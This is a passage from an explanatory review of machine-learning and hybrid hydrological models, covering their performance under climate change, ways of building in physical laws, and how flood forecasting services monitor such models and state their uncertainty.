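The second source of evidence was a set of real rivers in climates like the projected ones. For each of the 148 catchments and each of the 22 climate models, Martel and colleagues searched the 1,000 additional catchments for the ten closest matches. They compared 27 values: catchment area, and average temperature and precipitation for the year and for each month. They then checked how closely each model's simulated future flow through the year resembled the average measured flow of the ten matches.

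Across the 3,256 cases, the continental LSTM had the smallest typical difference, followed by the regional LSTM. The gaps between models were small but consistent, and the continental LSTM's advantage came mostly in winter and spring. Martel and colleagues concluded that the continental LSTM was the most suitable of the six models for climate studies.

This test is partly circular because the continental LSTM had trained on the measured flows of the same 1,000 catchments. If it learned to predict that a warmed Montréal would behave like Philadelphia, it would score well whether or not the real Montréal will behave that way. The regional LSTM's second place is better evidence, because it had not trained on data from those rivers and still came closer than the conceptual models. Even so, the test relies on the disputed assumption that present differences between places predict future changes.

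Another weakness of the whole comparison is that all six models received only temperature, rain and snowfall. The conceptual models therefore calculated PET from temperature, and the networks had no data on sunlight. As in the Great Lakes experiment, all six could exaggerate drying under warming, and their agreement on yearly flow would not reveal the error.

Martel and colleagues are more cautious about floods. They suggest that conceptual models may still be better for rare events because the training data contain few of them. They also say the LSTMs' advantage over the best conceptual model is sometimes modest.

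### Why another place is an imperfect substitute

A warmer Montréal will still differ from Philadelphia in ways that affect its rivers. The last ice sheet covered Montréal but stopped north of Philadelphia, so the soils have different histories. Montréal is also farther north, so it will still receive less sunlight over the year. A model can account for such differences only if its attributes describe them well. Martel and colleagues used 15 attributes, including soil porosity and land cover, but porosity alone doesn't determine how much water a soil can store for plants.

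Vegetation changes more slowly than the weather. Suppose a forested catchment dries until it receives 700 mm of rain a year. In places that have long been that dry, grassland evaporates 550 mm and leaves 150 mm for the river. The forest may survive for decades and evaporate 620 mm, leaving only 80 mm. A network trained on the grassland catchments would overestimate the flow by almost 90% until the trees died or were cut down. Giving the network the correct land cover would help, but it would also need examples of forests out of balance with their climate, which are rare because vegetation in most places has had centuries to adjust. A conceptual model calibrated on the old forest might predict the flow better at first, but worse once the vegetation changed.

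Training on more rivers can't cover future carbon dioxide levels, because the concentration is nearly the same everywhere. Plants tend to open their leaf pores less when there is more carbon dioxide, which saves water, but they may also grow more leaves, which uses water. Over the period Martel and colleagues used to train their networks, the concentration rose from about 340 to 373 parts per million. In the high-emissions scenario they used, it passes 1,000 before 2100. None of their six models takes carbon dioxide as an input, so the conceptual models have this problem too.

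Some future climates also have no present match. The hottest regions on Earth, for example, have no warmer region to supply training data. Martel and colleagues argue that the continental LSTM can interpolate even under extreme warming. This is correct for yearly average temperature, because their warmest catchment would reach about 20 °C with 8.7 °C of warming, still below the 21.8 °C of the warmest additional catchment. But their wettest catchment receives 1,425 mm of precipitation a year, compared with 1,570 mm for the wettest additional one. An increase of just over 10% would take it outside the range of yearly averages in the training data, and most of the climate models project a larger increase for the region.

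A catchment undergoing change can also behave unlike any catchment under stable conditions, as many did during Australia's Millennium Drought. Adding catchments that have always been dry to the training data would not teach a network how a wetter catchment responds to its eighth year of drought.

### Gaps in river data

The method also depends on having flow records from the right places. Nearing and colleagues report that only a few per cent of the world's watersheds have gauges, and that countries with a larger gross domestic product tend to have longer public flow records. *Flood hazard potential reveals global floodplain settlement patterns* notes that flow measurements are particularly sparse in arid areas. For a temperate country that is expected to become hotter and drier, there may therefore be few records from places that already have that climate. Studies cited in *Towards Operational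 Streamflow Forecasting in the Limpopo River Basin* (Tlhomole, Borgomeo and colleagues, 2026) also show that the number of active gauges has fallen since the 1980s.

Tlhomole and colleagues trained LSTMs on 53 South African gauges in the Limpopo basin, which covers about 408,000 square kilometres of southern Africa and has at least 345 dams. With rainfall as the only input, the median NSE was −0.38. With more weather variables and catchment attributes, it rose to 0.11, but 16 of the 53 gauges still had scores below zero.

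At a gauge just below the Hartbeespoort Dam, training on that gauge alone worked better than training on the whole basin, with an NSE of 0.31 compared with 0.01 for the same weather inputs. Adding satellite-based data on the reservoir's level raised the single-gauge score to 0.42. The operator decides when the dam releases water, and a model can't learn those decisions from data on other rivers. The standard American set of 531 catchments contains few such cases because its compilers chose rivers with little human influence.

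Tlhomole and colleagues see their results as contrary to the advice to train on large, diverse datasets. The results are weak evidence against that advice, because 53 gauges in one dry basin are neither numerous nor diverse, and the networks received only 30 days of past weather, too little to represent a whole wet season. The study does show that success on largely natural American rivers may not carry over to a dry, heavily managed basin.

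### Do more catchments make the response to warming more realistic?

Published findings conflict on whether training on many rivers helps. In an Eos editors' highlight on the Californian warming test, Kollet (2022) called diverse training data key to projecting river flow in a changed climate, because the nationwide LSTM had predicted far fewer implausible increases in runoff. Martel and colleagues' results also support this, since adding catchments reduced the LSTM's response to warming. Around the Great Lakes, however, Wi and Steinschneider's nationwide network exaggerated the loss of flow even more than their regional ones did.

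These results are easier to reconcile given that the studies used different comparisons. Martel and colleagues found that the continental LSTM predicted a smaller loss of water under warming than conceptual models with temperature-based PET did. Those models probably overestimate the loss, so the LSTM could predict a smaller loss and still overestimate it. Wider training seems to correct the direction of a model's response more reliably than its size.

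The number of catchments may also matter less than their variety. Adding 1,000 rivers between Montréal and Florida gives a network many more examples of warmer places, but nearly all of them are also sunnier. To separate the effects of warmth and sunlight, the network would need data on sunlight and more catchments that break the pattern, such as cold, sunny mountains and mild, cloudy coasts. A hydrologist can check whether the training has worked by training the network only on the cold rivers and testing it on the warm ones. If it fails this test, it is unlikely to extrapolate safely to a climate warmer than any in its full training set.

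Two German studies suggest that training data alone may not be enough to cover future conditions. Ley, Bormann and Casper (2025) concluded that an LSTM needs physical restrictions to simulate plausible flow in climates beyond its training range. Ley-Lützenkirchen (2025) could not derive a robust change in future flow from LSTMs for the Ems catchment in north-western Germany, even though the LSTMs represented soil moisture realistically.

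## Building physical laws into a learned model

If no river on record matches the climate a planner expects, a developer can build into the network physical laws that will still hold in that climate, such as conservation of water. There are four main ways to do this. Developers can penalise the network during training when it breaks a law, redesign its memory so that it can't lose water, use it to correct the output of a process-based model, or use it to set that model's parameters.

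### A penalty for breaking a rule

A penalty adds a second term to the loss that training minimises:

loss = flow error + λ × violation

The network receives the same weather and catchment attributes as a plain LSTM and still learns the whole relation between these inputs and flow. The violation measures how badly its output breaks a chosen rule, and the developer sets the weight λ. For example, to encourage a sensible response to warming, the developer could run each batch twice, the second time with the air 2 °C warmer, and count any rise in yearly runoff as a violation. This check needs no flow measurements from a warmer climate, so the penalty can cover conditions that no record contains.

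However, a penalty does not guarantee that the model obeys the rule, because training trades violations off against flow error. Suppose one set of weights has a flow error of 1.00 and a violation of 0.20, and another has a flow error of 1.10 and a violation of 0.05. With a penalty weight λ of 0.1, the totals are 1.02 and 1.105, so training selects the first set. With λ at 1, the totals are 1.20 and 1.15, so training selects the second set, which still violates the rule by 0.05.

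The rule can also be too weak. Around the Great Lakes, the LSTM already predicted less runoff under warming, but the decrease was too large, so a penalty for responding in the wrong direction would not have helped. Once a developer has trained a network on a perturbation test, passing that test is no longer independent evidence.

### A memory that can't lose water

The mass-conserving LSTM, which Hoedt and colleagues introduced in 2021, makes conservation part of the arithmetic. Its cell state is in millimetres of water, and each day it follows three equations:

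m(t) = R(t) c(t−1) + i(t) P(t)

release(t) = o(t) × m(t)

c(t) = [1 − o(t)] × m(t)

P is the day's precipitation. The input gate i divides it among the cells in shares that add up to 1. R is a table of shares that moves yesterday's water between cells without gain or loss, and o is the share of its water that each cell releases. The network learns how to set all these shares. Temperature, other weather and the catchment's attributes affect only the shares, so they can redirect water but not create it. One cell's release leaves the catchment as evaporation and other losses, and the other cells' releases go to the river.

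Take a day with 20 mm of rain and a network with three cells. The names "slow" and "fast" are only labels for this example, because the network works out for itself what each cell does. The input gate gives the cells 20%, 50% and 30% of the rain:

| Water in mm | Evaporation cell | Slow cell | Fast cell | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yesterday | 2 | 100 | 10 | 112 |
| After moving water between cells | 4 | 100 | 8 | 112 |
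| After adding the rain | 8 | 110 | 14 | 132 |
| Share released | 50% | 1% | 50% | |
| Released | 4.0 | 1.1 | 7.0 | 12.1 |
| Left for tomorrow | 4.0 | 108.9 | 7.0 | 119.9 |

The river gets 8.1 mm, 4 mm evaporates, and the other 7.9 mm of the rain goes into storage. The three amounts would add up to the rainfall with any weights and in any climate. The design also has no fixed ceiling on flow, because it releases a share of the stored water rather than a bounded amount.

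But the split between the river and the air could still be wrong. If the input gate had sent 60% of the rain to the evaporation cell, 30% to the slow cell and 10% to the fast one, the river would have received only 6.1 mm, and the water balance would still have closed. This is why the mass-conserving Great Lakes networks did not respond realistically to warming until Wi and Steinschneider also limited evaporation.

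Developers can add further rules about physical processes, but a rule may not suit every catchment. In *Process-Aware AI for Rainfall-Runoff Modeling*, Farmani, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found that adding drainage to a mass-conserving network improved its performance in arid and snowy catchments but worsened it in rain-dominated ones.

### The cost of strict conservation

*From hydrological laws to catchment models* (Xia, 2026) reports that the mass-conserving LSTM comes within 0.02 of a plain LSTM in median NSE. The usual explanation for its slightly lower accuracy is that gauges miss some precipitation. A plain LSTM can learn to correct for the missing water, but a mass-conserving one can do so only by simulating less evaporation. Even with no evaporation, it can't produce 600 mm of yearly runoff from 550 mm of recorded precipitation.

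Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2023), in *On strictly enforced mass conservation constraints for modelling the Rainfall-Runoff process*, tested this explanation with two weather datasets that differ in total long-term precipitation. Strict conservation reduced accuracy slightly, and the unconstrained networks learned to adjust for biases in the data. But this explained only a little of the LSTM's lead over conceptual models, so a process-based model that is much less accurate than an LSTM probably has problems besides its mass conservation constraint.

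The loss of accuracy is concentrated in a few catchments. *To bucket or not to bucket?* (Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues, 2024) compared models in 669 British catchments. A hybrid that conserves water had an NSE below zero in 44 of them, compared with three for a plain LSTM. In 37 of those 44, the conceptual model inside the hybrid also did very badly on its own, which suggests that the input data are at fault. Sometimes the problem is the catchment's boundary rather than the data. Costa Beck, a spring-fed English stream, carries more water than falls on its catchment because groundwater flows in from outside. When Xia added a term for such inflow to a conceptual model, its NSE there rose from −4.2 to 0.33.

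An LSTM's freedom to correct its precipitation data is less clearly an advantage in a changing climate. If a gauge catches 80% of snow but all of the rain, the right correction shrinks as more precipitation falls as rain. An LSTM that has tied the correction to cold days would adjust, but one that has tied it to the catchment's attributes would keep adding water that is no longer missing, and ordinary test scores can't show which of the two a model has learned.

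### Correcting a process-based model's output

A developer can also leave the process-based model as it is and train a network to correct it:

flow = model's flow + correction(weather, attributes, model's flow)

The network takes the simulated flow and the weather as inputs, sometimes with the process-based model's snow and soil stores, and learns only the correction to the simulated flow. Bohl and colleagues mention this as one of the simplest kinds of hybrid, and it suits an agency that already runs a process-based model and doesn't want to replace it.

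Adding a learned correction to a process-based model's output guarantees very little, though. The process-based model obeys the water balance, but the correction does not, so neither does the sum. In 2021 Frame and others corrected the US National Water Model in this way and improved it considerably. But an LSTM that received only the weather did about as well, so the physical model had added little that the network could not learn without it.

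The network also learns its correction from past errors. If a process-based model has always overestimated yearly runoff by 100 mm because it simulates too little evaporation, the network learns to subtract about 100 mm. When warming increases the error to 130 mm, the training data contain no example of the larger correction. A developer could cap the correction at, say, 20% of the simulated flow, but the result would then stay close to the process-based model even where that model is wrong.

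### A network that sets HBV's parameters

In the design that most hydrologists now mean by a hybrid, the network never produces a flow. It produces parameters, and HBV calculates the flow from them:

θ = LSTM(weather, attributes)

flow = HBV(precipitation, temperature, PET; θ)

In *Differentiable, learnable, regionalized process-based models with physical outputs can approach state-of-the-art hydrologic prediction accuracy* (2022), Feng, Liu and colleagues trained both parts together on many catchments. They wrote HBV in a differentiable form, meaning that calculus can be used to trace an error in flow back through its equations to the network's weights. Each parameter in θ can stay fixed throughout a simulation or change daily, whereas the original HBV allows only fixed values.

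Consider 20 mm of rain on snow-free ground. The soil holds 150 mm and is wet enough to evaporate at the full potential rate of 3 mm. The two groundwater stores hold 10 mm and 99 mm. The network sets FC at 250 mm and BETA at 2, so the soil is 60% full and passes on 0.6² = 36% of the rain, or 7.2 mm. That brings the upper groundwater store to 17.2 mm. It leaks 1 mm into the lower store and releases a fifth of the remainder, which is 3.2 mm. The lower store releases 1% of its 100 mm. The river therefore gets 4.2 mm, before HBV spreads the flow over several days. If the network sets BETA at 1 instead, the same day looks different:

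| Water in mm | BETA = 2 | BETA = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Passed on by the soil | 7.2 | 12.0 |
| Evaporation | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| River flow | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| Added to storage | 12.8 | 11.8 |

Both columns add up to the 20 mm of rain. HBV's equations keep the water balance closed, limit evaporation to the supplied PET and make water pass through the stores in order, whatever values the network outputs. (The code still needs checking, since a hybrid in the HydroTuring benchmark produced more runoff than rain in one run.) But the equations do not ensure that a BETA of 1 is correct, and they do not improve HBV's melt rule or the PET formula.

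The hybrid design is nearly as accurate as a plain LSTM. *An argument for parsimony in differentiable hydrologic models* (Poudel and Steinschneider, 2026) reports that the model of Feng and colleagues had a median NSE of 0.714 on American catchments with fixed parameters and 0.732 when some parameters changed daily. The better version was within 0.02 of an LSTM. In Britain, Acuña Espinoza and colleagues measured 0.84 for their hybrid, 0.87 for an LSTM and 0.76 for the conceptual model calibrated separately on each river.

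### Networks that make up for a damaged model

Supporters also claim that hybrid models are easier to understand. If a model contains a soil store and predicts well, the soil store may be right. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues tested this by damaging the physical part of the model.

Their conceptual model is a close relative of HBV with five stores, and an LSTM set its eight parameters every day. In one experiment they replaced all five stores with a single bucket. In another they removed the fast-flow store and reversed the order of the others, so that rain had to pass through the deep groundwater before it could reach the soil. The median NSEs across the 669 catchments were:

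| Physical part | Fixed parameters | Daily parameters from an LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Five stores | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| One bucket | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Stores in reverse order | 0.51 | 0.80 |

The single bucket did slightly better than the realistic model, and even the reversed model beat the properly built conceptual model with fixed parameters. The result was much the same in 60 nearly natural catchments, so reservoirs and water transfers don't explain it.

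A network can do this with one bucket. Each day, the network sets a number k anywhere from 1 to 500, and the bucket releases its contents divided by k. A bucket holding 100 mm can therefore release anywhere from 0.2 to 100 mm that day. The water balance limits total flow over months and years but hardly restricts the next day's flow, so the LSTM can do the forecasting by setting k.

Acuña Espinoza and colleagues then compared the hybrid's soil store with ERA5-Land, a gridded reconstruction of past land conditions. The typical correlation was 0.86, although the hybrid had never trained on soil moisture. This is weak evidence for the hybrid's structure, because the reversed model reached 0.85 and the single bucket 0.82. Soil moisture mostly follows rain and evaporation, so almost any store with those inputs will rise and fall at the right times. A plain LSTM also contains information about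 soil moisture. Lees and colleagues trained a simple model to estimate soil moisture from an LSTM's cell states and got a correlation of 0.90, though their method needs some soil moisture data for training.

The daily parameters can reveal a problem. In one catchment they followed the seasons, which may be realistic, but in another they varied erratically from day to day, and NSE rose to 0.90 from 0.73 with the conceptual model alone. A complete model would need only constant parameters, so the network was probably compensating for something missing from the conceptual model. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues concluded that daily parameters partly compromise a model's physical meaning, and they saw no considerable advantage in adding the stores.

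That last judgement goes a little further than the experiments, since the training and test years had similar climates. The results show that a hybrid's good score is not evidence that its internal structure is right. They don't show whether the realistic structure would perform better under warming than the reversed one. Song and colleagues also view changing parameters more favourably. Their hybrid simulated extremes better when it had more changing parameters, and adding them had little effect on the variables it had not been trained on.

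### Sixteen copies of HBV

Fixing the parameters prevents the network from adjusting the flow day by day, but many hybrids get their flexibility another way. Feng and colleagues ran 16 copies of HBV in parallel with different parameters and averaged their flows. *Distinct hydrologic response patterns and trends worldwide revealed by physics-embedded learning* (Ji, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes the copies as representing different parts of a catchment, such as steep slopes and valley floors, but nothing links a particular copy to a particular slope.

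Poudel and Steinschneider measured how much the averaging contributes, using 531 American catchments and keeping a fifth of them out of training. One set of models used an LSTM to choose the parameters. The other used a much simpler network that takes only the fixed attributes as input and gives each catchment one permanent set of parameter values.

| Median NSE | One copy | 16 copies |
|---|---|---|
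| Simple network, new years | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| LSTM, new years | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Simple network, new catchments | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| LSTM, new catchments | 0.59 | 0.62 |

Averaging 16 copies improved NSE by 0.03 to 0.09 and removed the LSTM's advantage. So these hybrids succeed partly because of averaging, which also improves many kinds of forecast without physics. Training reduces only the error of the average, so the individual copies need not be realistic, and a user who wants to know how much water is in the soil gets 16 separate estimates.

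Poudel and Steinschneider also shuffled the catchment attributes to test what the network learns from them, so that a desert catchment might receive the soil, forest and climate of a wet one. The simple network's median NSE fell only from 0.71 to 0.68 for new years on the training rivers, but from 0.63 to 0.47 for new catchments. When they supplied only latitude and longitude, the score on new catchments was 0.62, almost the same as with all 30 attributes.

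The network probably uses the attributes partly to identify each training river and reproduce what it learned about that river, and partly to locate rivers on the map and apply what it learned from their neighbours. Poudel and Steinschneider say the network may still extract some physical meaning from the attributes. The gauges in the American dataset are also close together, so location may be less useful where gauges are far apart. Poudel and Steinschneider did not test any of their models in a changed climate.

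### CaRT+

If a network can compensate for what a conceptual model lacks, perhaps someone can identify the missing parts and write them down. Xia tried to do this in November 2026 with CaRT+, a model with 14 state variables and 35 parameters per catchment.

Xia began with a simpler model with 11 parameters and three laws. The laws are that water is conserved, that it flows only from higher to lower potential, and that a model that averages over varied land must account for the lost variety through a dependence on past weather. AI agents (Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex) then helped Xia improve the model in a loop. In each round, they looked for a pattern in the errors, took a possible cause from the hydrological literature, wrote it as an equation that the three laws allow, and trained the new version several times. Xia kept the change if it improved results on a set of development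 years. The agents could turn an error pattern into a trained candidate within hours, though Xia often had to redirect them.

In rain-fed American catchments, for instance, the model simulated too little flow in spring and too much in autumn, and these errors followed the growth and fading of vegetation. Xia made evaporation depend on a plant activity variable that follows temperature with a delay. This change and a term for plants drawing on groundwater together raised the typical NSE by 0.015 in the American catchments, more than any other group of changes, but by only 0.001 in Britain.

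The finished model matches single LSTMs that received the same inputs. Median NSEs for 2011–2019, on catchments with earlier flow data in the training set, were:

| | Britain | United States | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catchments | 602 | 593 | 505 |
| CaRT+ | 0.863 | 0.765 | 0.778 |
| LSTM | 0.869 | 0.751 | 0.762 |
| Differentiable HBV, 16 copies | 0.832 | 0.713 | 0.748 |
| HBV | 0.825 | 0.690 | 0.707 |

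The three datasets cover about 1,900 catchments, including those Xia held out of training. Xia describes the model as having no neural network inside, which is true of the daily calculation, but a network still chooses the 35 parameters from the catchment's attributes. It chooses them once per catchment and can't adjust them to the weather. The result is therefore much better evidence for the equations than a high score from a hybrid whose parameters change daily.

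LSTMs still have some advantages over CaRT+. Averaging three LSTMs gives a larger improvement than averaging three copies of CaRT+, and puts the LSTMs ahead again by about 0.01. They are also better on the held-out catchments in the United States (0.719 against 0.674) and Australia (0.692 against 0.614). Many of the worst failures there were in dry catchments, where the network failed to predict from the attributes how little of the rain reaches the river. Xia acknowledges that a good fit to flow doesn't show that each process is real. Confirming that would require independent measurements of soil water, groundwater and evaporation.

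None of the main comparisons involves fitting CaRT+ in one climate and testing it in another. The Australian catchments are drier than the British and American ones and were not used to design the equations, so they are a good test of the structure. But Xia trained the parameters on Australian data from 1989–2008, a period that includes most of the Millennium Drought.

The Australian test years with unusually low rainfall, mostly 2018 and 2019, come closest to a contrasting climate. In those years, CaRT+ overestimated flow by 17% in the typical catchment, while HBV predicted about two and a half times the observed flow. The LSTM overestimated flow by 7%, and its NSE was typically 0.036 higher than that of CaRT+. CaRT+ therefore avoids much of the usual failure of conceptual models in dry years, but on this evidence it is no safer than an LSTM. There is no evidence yet about how it performs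 under warming.

### Laws that survive warming and rules that may not

Water is conserved in any climate, but conservation alone does little to constrain how much runoff will change. In a catchment with 1,000 mm of precipitation a year, it allows any long-term runoff from 0 to 1,000 mm. Limiting evaporation to a PET of 600 mm raises the minimum to 400 mm, but that minimum depends on the PET formula. With 4 °C of warming, it would fall to 352 mm with the energy-based formula from the earlier example and to 238 mm with the Hamon formula. Poudel and Steinschneider's version of HBV uses the Hamon formula, so it would probably exaggerate drying in a warmer climate even though it conserves water.

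Snowmelt rules have the same weakness. Suppose HBV melts 3 mm per degree above freezing, and another rule melts 2 mm per degree plus 5 mm for a typical spring day's sunshine. At 5 °C both melt 15 mm. If the air warms by 2 °C and the sunshine stays the same, the first rule gives 21 mm and the second 19 mm. Xia compared years with warmer and cooler springs in snowy American catchments and found that the melt season shifted more with temperature in a model with the temperature-only rule than in the real rivers. CaRT+ therefore has an extra melt term based on PET. The term changed the typical NSE for American catchments by only 0.0002, so a developer who kept only changes that raise the overall score would have discarded it.

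This may partly explain why Bohl and colleagues' hybrid generally lost less accuracy than an LSTM under warming, but not in snow catchments. In the warmer years, the hybrid still conserved the same quantities, but it also still used its old melt rule, which may no longer have been accurate.

Building physical laws into a model helps most when the inputs shift in a way those laws describe correctly, such as rain heavier than any on record. However, the mass-conserving LSTM underestimated floods, which shows that the water's route matters as well as its amount.

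Enforcing the water balance does not protect a model against a relation shift, as the Australian drought showed. If trees start to draw more water from the ground, a hybrid could in principle update its soil parameters, provided someone supplied the new land cover. But the network would need to have learned how trees affect water, and the results with shuffled attributes suggest that it may have learned mainly where the catchment is. If so, changing "grass" to "forest" in its inputs might make it treat the catchment as if it were somewhere else.

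## Running a model in service: uncertainty, monitoring and revision

A model in service runs on live data. Its weather inputs are partly forecasts, some arrive late or not at all, and people act on the output before anyone has measured the flow. The operator has to state how uncertain each flow forecast is, notice when the errors change, and decide when to retrain the model.

### Three forecasting services in 2026

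The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has added a learned model, AIFL, to complement GloFAS, the process-based global system it runs. In *AIFL*, Taccari, Tazi and colleagues (2026) describe a single LSTM that takes in 180 days of weather and 203 catchment attributes and predicts daily flow for ten days. They trained it in two stages because historical and live weather data differ. The first stage used ERA5-Land, a reconstruction of past weather, for 1980–2019 at 18,588 gauges. The second used ECMWF's own forecasts for 2016–2019 at 2,010 gauges, so the network could adjust to their errors.

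Taccari and colleagues checked AIFL against measured flow at 2,003 gauges from 2021 to September 2024. Its median score on a slightly modified KGE was 0.66 with weather forecasts made one day ahead and 0.22 with those made ten days ahead. A dashboard shows forecasts for about 20,000 stations and keeps old ones on view, so users can compare them with what happened. In February 2026, Taccari still listed real-time verification and a daily comparison with other operational models as future work in *Destination Earth*.

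*Extending Medium-Range Global Flood Forecasts* (Cohen, Amira and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's current model, which is also an LSTM. It was trained on data from nearly 16,000 gauges and uses four weather products, including one from an AI weather model. A small network encodes each product, and the LSTM receives the average of the available encodings, so the model can still produce a forecast when a satellite feed is missing. In tests on 1,223 catchments, its forecasts six days ahead on gauged rivers were about as accurate as the previous version's same-day estimates. On ungauged rivers, the gain was only one day. Google's *Flood Hub*, the public website for the forecasts, carries a notice that conditions are approximate and that users should check official sources. National authorities therefore still decide whether to issue warnings.

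The Czech Hydrometeorological Institute (CHMI), one such authority, tested Google's LSTM. Nearing and Cohen, in *The next chapter in flood resilience*, report that the forecasts were comparable in quality to those of locally calibrated conceptual models, though they give no scores. CHMI also connected the LSTM to Delft-FEWS, software that many flood services use to run their models. CHMI's internal page, *Hydrological river flow forecasts for experts*, plots measured flow beside the latest and previous forecasts from two weather models, plus an ensemble, so a forecaster can see whether successive runs agree. Official information for the public appears on a separate site.

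Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Community HydroAgent*, note that forecasters at flood services usually adjust the output of process-based models for errors in the rain data and the model before publishing it. Their system uses a large language model to compare a coming storm with past floods and suggest a range for the peak. That range then guides the choice of parameters for a conceptual model. The system stops at three points for an expert's approval.

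### Which floods count as correctly predicted

AIFL's alerts compare each forecast with thresholds from the model's own simulated past, as in the tests of Google's earlier model, so a constant bias doesn't affect them. Taccari and colleagues also scored the alerts with thresholds from measured flows, and in both cases counted only floods predicted for the correct day:

| Flood size | False alerts, model's thresholds | False alerts, measured thresholds | Floods detected, model's thresholds | Floods detected, measured thresholds |
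|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-year | 16% | 59% | 31% | 46% |
| 5-year | 14% | 63% | 14% | 35% |
| 10-year | 0% | 71% | 0% | 25% |
| 20-year | 0% | 88% | 0% | 0% |

In ECMWF's announcement of the model, Taccari and colleagues reported zero false alarms for all floods up to the 50-year level, but the table shows false alarms for the smaller floods. For the larger ones, the model had no false alarms on its own thresholds because it gave no alerts.

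In *When are AI models ready for deployment?*, Li, Razavi and colleagues (2026) re-scored Google's 2024 model using measured thresholds and requiring forecasts to match the day of the flood. The model missed 94% of ten-year floods, and 93% of its alerts were false. They concluded that the evidence did not support using it for real warnings. The same-day rule is harsh, since a forecast that crosses the threshold just after midnight instead of just before counts as both a miss and a false alarm. But even under the original rules, which allowed two days either way, the model missed 66% of ten-year floods, and 68% of its alerts were false. It still did better than GloFAS, and these results don't apply directly to Google's newer version.

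If warming changes a model's bias, thresholds from its own past no longer match its new forecasts.

### How a learned model states its uncertainty

AIFL predicts one number per day. Google's network outputs a probability distribution, a mixture of asymmetric Laplace curves, which have a sharp peak and a different tail on each side. Training adjusts the network to give the measured flows as high a probability as possible. For a single symmetric Laplace curve with scale b, this means minimising

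loss = ln(2b) + |error| / b

A small b lowers the first term but increases the loss from large errors. The average loss is lowest when b equals the average size of the error, and an 80% range extends 1.6b on either side of the centre. The network therefore learns the width of its range from past errors in similar conditions.

An ensemble is a set of model runs whose spread gives the range. The runs can differ in their weather forecasts, their trained networks or, as in the diffusion model of Wang and colleagues, their random noise. Each run of the diffusion model is a complete sequence of daily flows, so a reservoir operator who needs the week's total inflow can add up the days within each run. Adding up seven daily upper limits instead would give too high a total, because the river is unlikely to reach its limit every day. But an ensemble's spread reflects only what varies between the runs.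 If 50 weather forecasts feed one network that predicts snowmelt too early, all 50 runs share that error.

Conformal prediction can add a range to the forecasts of any model, including one that predicts a single number. The operator collects errors from forecasts that played no part in training and sorts them by size. With 99 errors, the range extends above and below the forecast by the size of the 80th smallest. If the next error comes from the same conditions, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks, so it has an 80% chance of falling within the range. That chance is the same for a poor model as for a good one, but it depends on old and new errors being interchangeable, which they may not be in a changing climate.

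### Counting how often the range is right

Suppose a model forecasts a river's spring runoff with an 80% range of ±30 mm. After ten years, the catchment begins to produce 25 mm less runoff from the same weather. The errors for ten years before and ten years after, sorted from lowest to highest, are:

| | Measured runoff minus forecast (mm) | Inside the range |
|---|---|---|
| Before the shift | −42, −28, −21, −12, −7, 4, 11, 19, 27, 38 | 8 of 10 |
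| After the shift | −67, −53, −46, −37, −32, −21, −14, −6, 2, 13 | 5 of 10 |

The errors are no more scattered than before, but the range now covers only five of the ten. Widening it to ±46 mm would bring coverage back to 8 of 10, but the forecast would still be too high. Lowering the forecast by 25 mm would restore the same coverage without widening the range. All five misses were observations below the range, which suggests that lowering the forecast is the right repair.

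Observed coverage figures often come from too few events to be conclusive. In tests on the South Yamhill River in Oregon, the ranges of Yang and colleagues contained the flood peak in 10 of 14 events and the flood volume in 11, with a 5% tolerance. Ten of 14 is 71%, but with so few floods the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 92%. The California forecast ranges that missed in 2021 are even weaker evidence, because they were all for the same runoff.

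Cohen and colleagues evaluated only the mean of the distribution predicted by Google's current model. In the public discussion of *Extending Medium-Range Global Flood Forecasts*, Oliver Konold and Karsten Schulz of BOKU University in Vienna asked for a test of the distribution itself, including how often daily peaks exceed its upper limits. This is a reasonable request for a flood service. They also pointed out that the AI weather input makes the forecast flows less variable at longer lead times, which could lower the predicted peaks.

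Good overall coverage can hide failures on floods. If an 80% range misses the measured flow on all of the 1% of days with the highest flow, total coverage falls by only 0.8 percentage points. An operator should therefore check coverage separately on days when the forecast was high. Selecting days by high measured flow would be an unfair test, because even a perfect range misses more often on days chosen that way.

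### Monitoring a model in service

The operator can check the inputs before the river responds. Comparing each variable with its training range is a start, but it misses unusual combinations. For two variables with correlation r, a better measure is the distance d:

d² = (x² − 2rxy + y²) / (1 − r²)

Here x and y are the two values, in standard deviations from their training means. Suppose temperature and sunlight have a correlation of 0.9. A day with both values at 1.5 has an ordinary distance of 1.5. A warm, cloudy day, with temperature at 1.5 and sunlight at −1.5, has a distance of 6.7, although neither value is unusual by itself. Totals over long periods, such as five-year rainfall, need the same check because a drought can consist entirely of ordinary dry days.

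Inputs can also shift because the data source changes. Taccari and colleagues compared wet-day rainfall in ERA5-Land and in ECMWF's forecasts using the Wasserstein distance. For two samples of equal size, this is the average gap between values of the same rank. For example, samples of 2, 5 and 11 mm and of 3, 5 and 16 mm have gaps of 1, 0 and 5 mm, so the distance is 2 mm, a third of the first sample's mean. The typical difference in their data was 4.5% of mean wet-day rainfall, but it exceeded 12% in about a tenth of catchments and reached 64% in one. An operator should repeat this comparison whenever the weather centre upgrades its model, and record which inputs were missing from each forecast.

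Once measured flows arrive, the operator should track the average error, keeping its sign. In the spring runoff example, a correct 80% range would contain five or fewer of ten outcomes about 3% of the time, so a count that low is fairly strong evidence that the range is wrong, but it takes ten years to collect. The average error can reveal a shift sooner. Yearly errors in the example scatter by about 25 mm, so after four years the standard error of their average is about 13 mm, and a shift of 25 mm is about twice that. The operator should also average each season separately. If snow begins to melt earlier, a model may predict too little flow in March and too much in June, and the two errors can cancel over the year.

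A simple benchmark helps distinguish a difficult year from a failing model. It could be the average flow for the calendar day, yesterday's measured flow, or the model that the new one replaced. If the benchmark and the network both get worse, the weather may have been hard to predict, but if only the network does, the operator has more reason to suspect it. A benchmark also shows when a forecast has no value. With weather forecasts made more than five days ahead, AIFL's median NSE was below zero, meaning its predictions were less accurate than using the river's mean flow.

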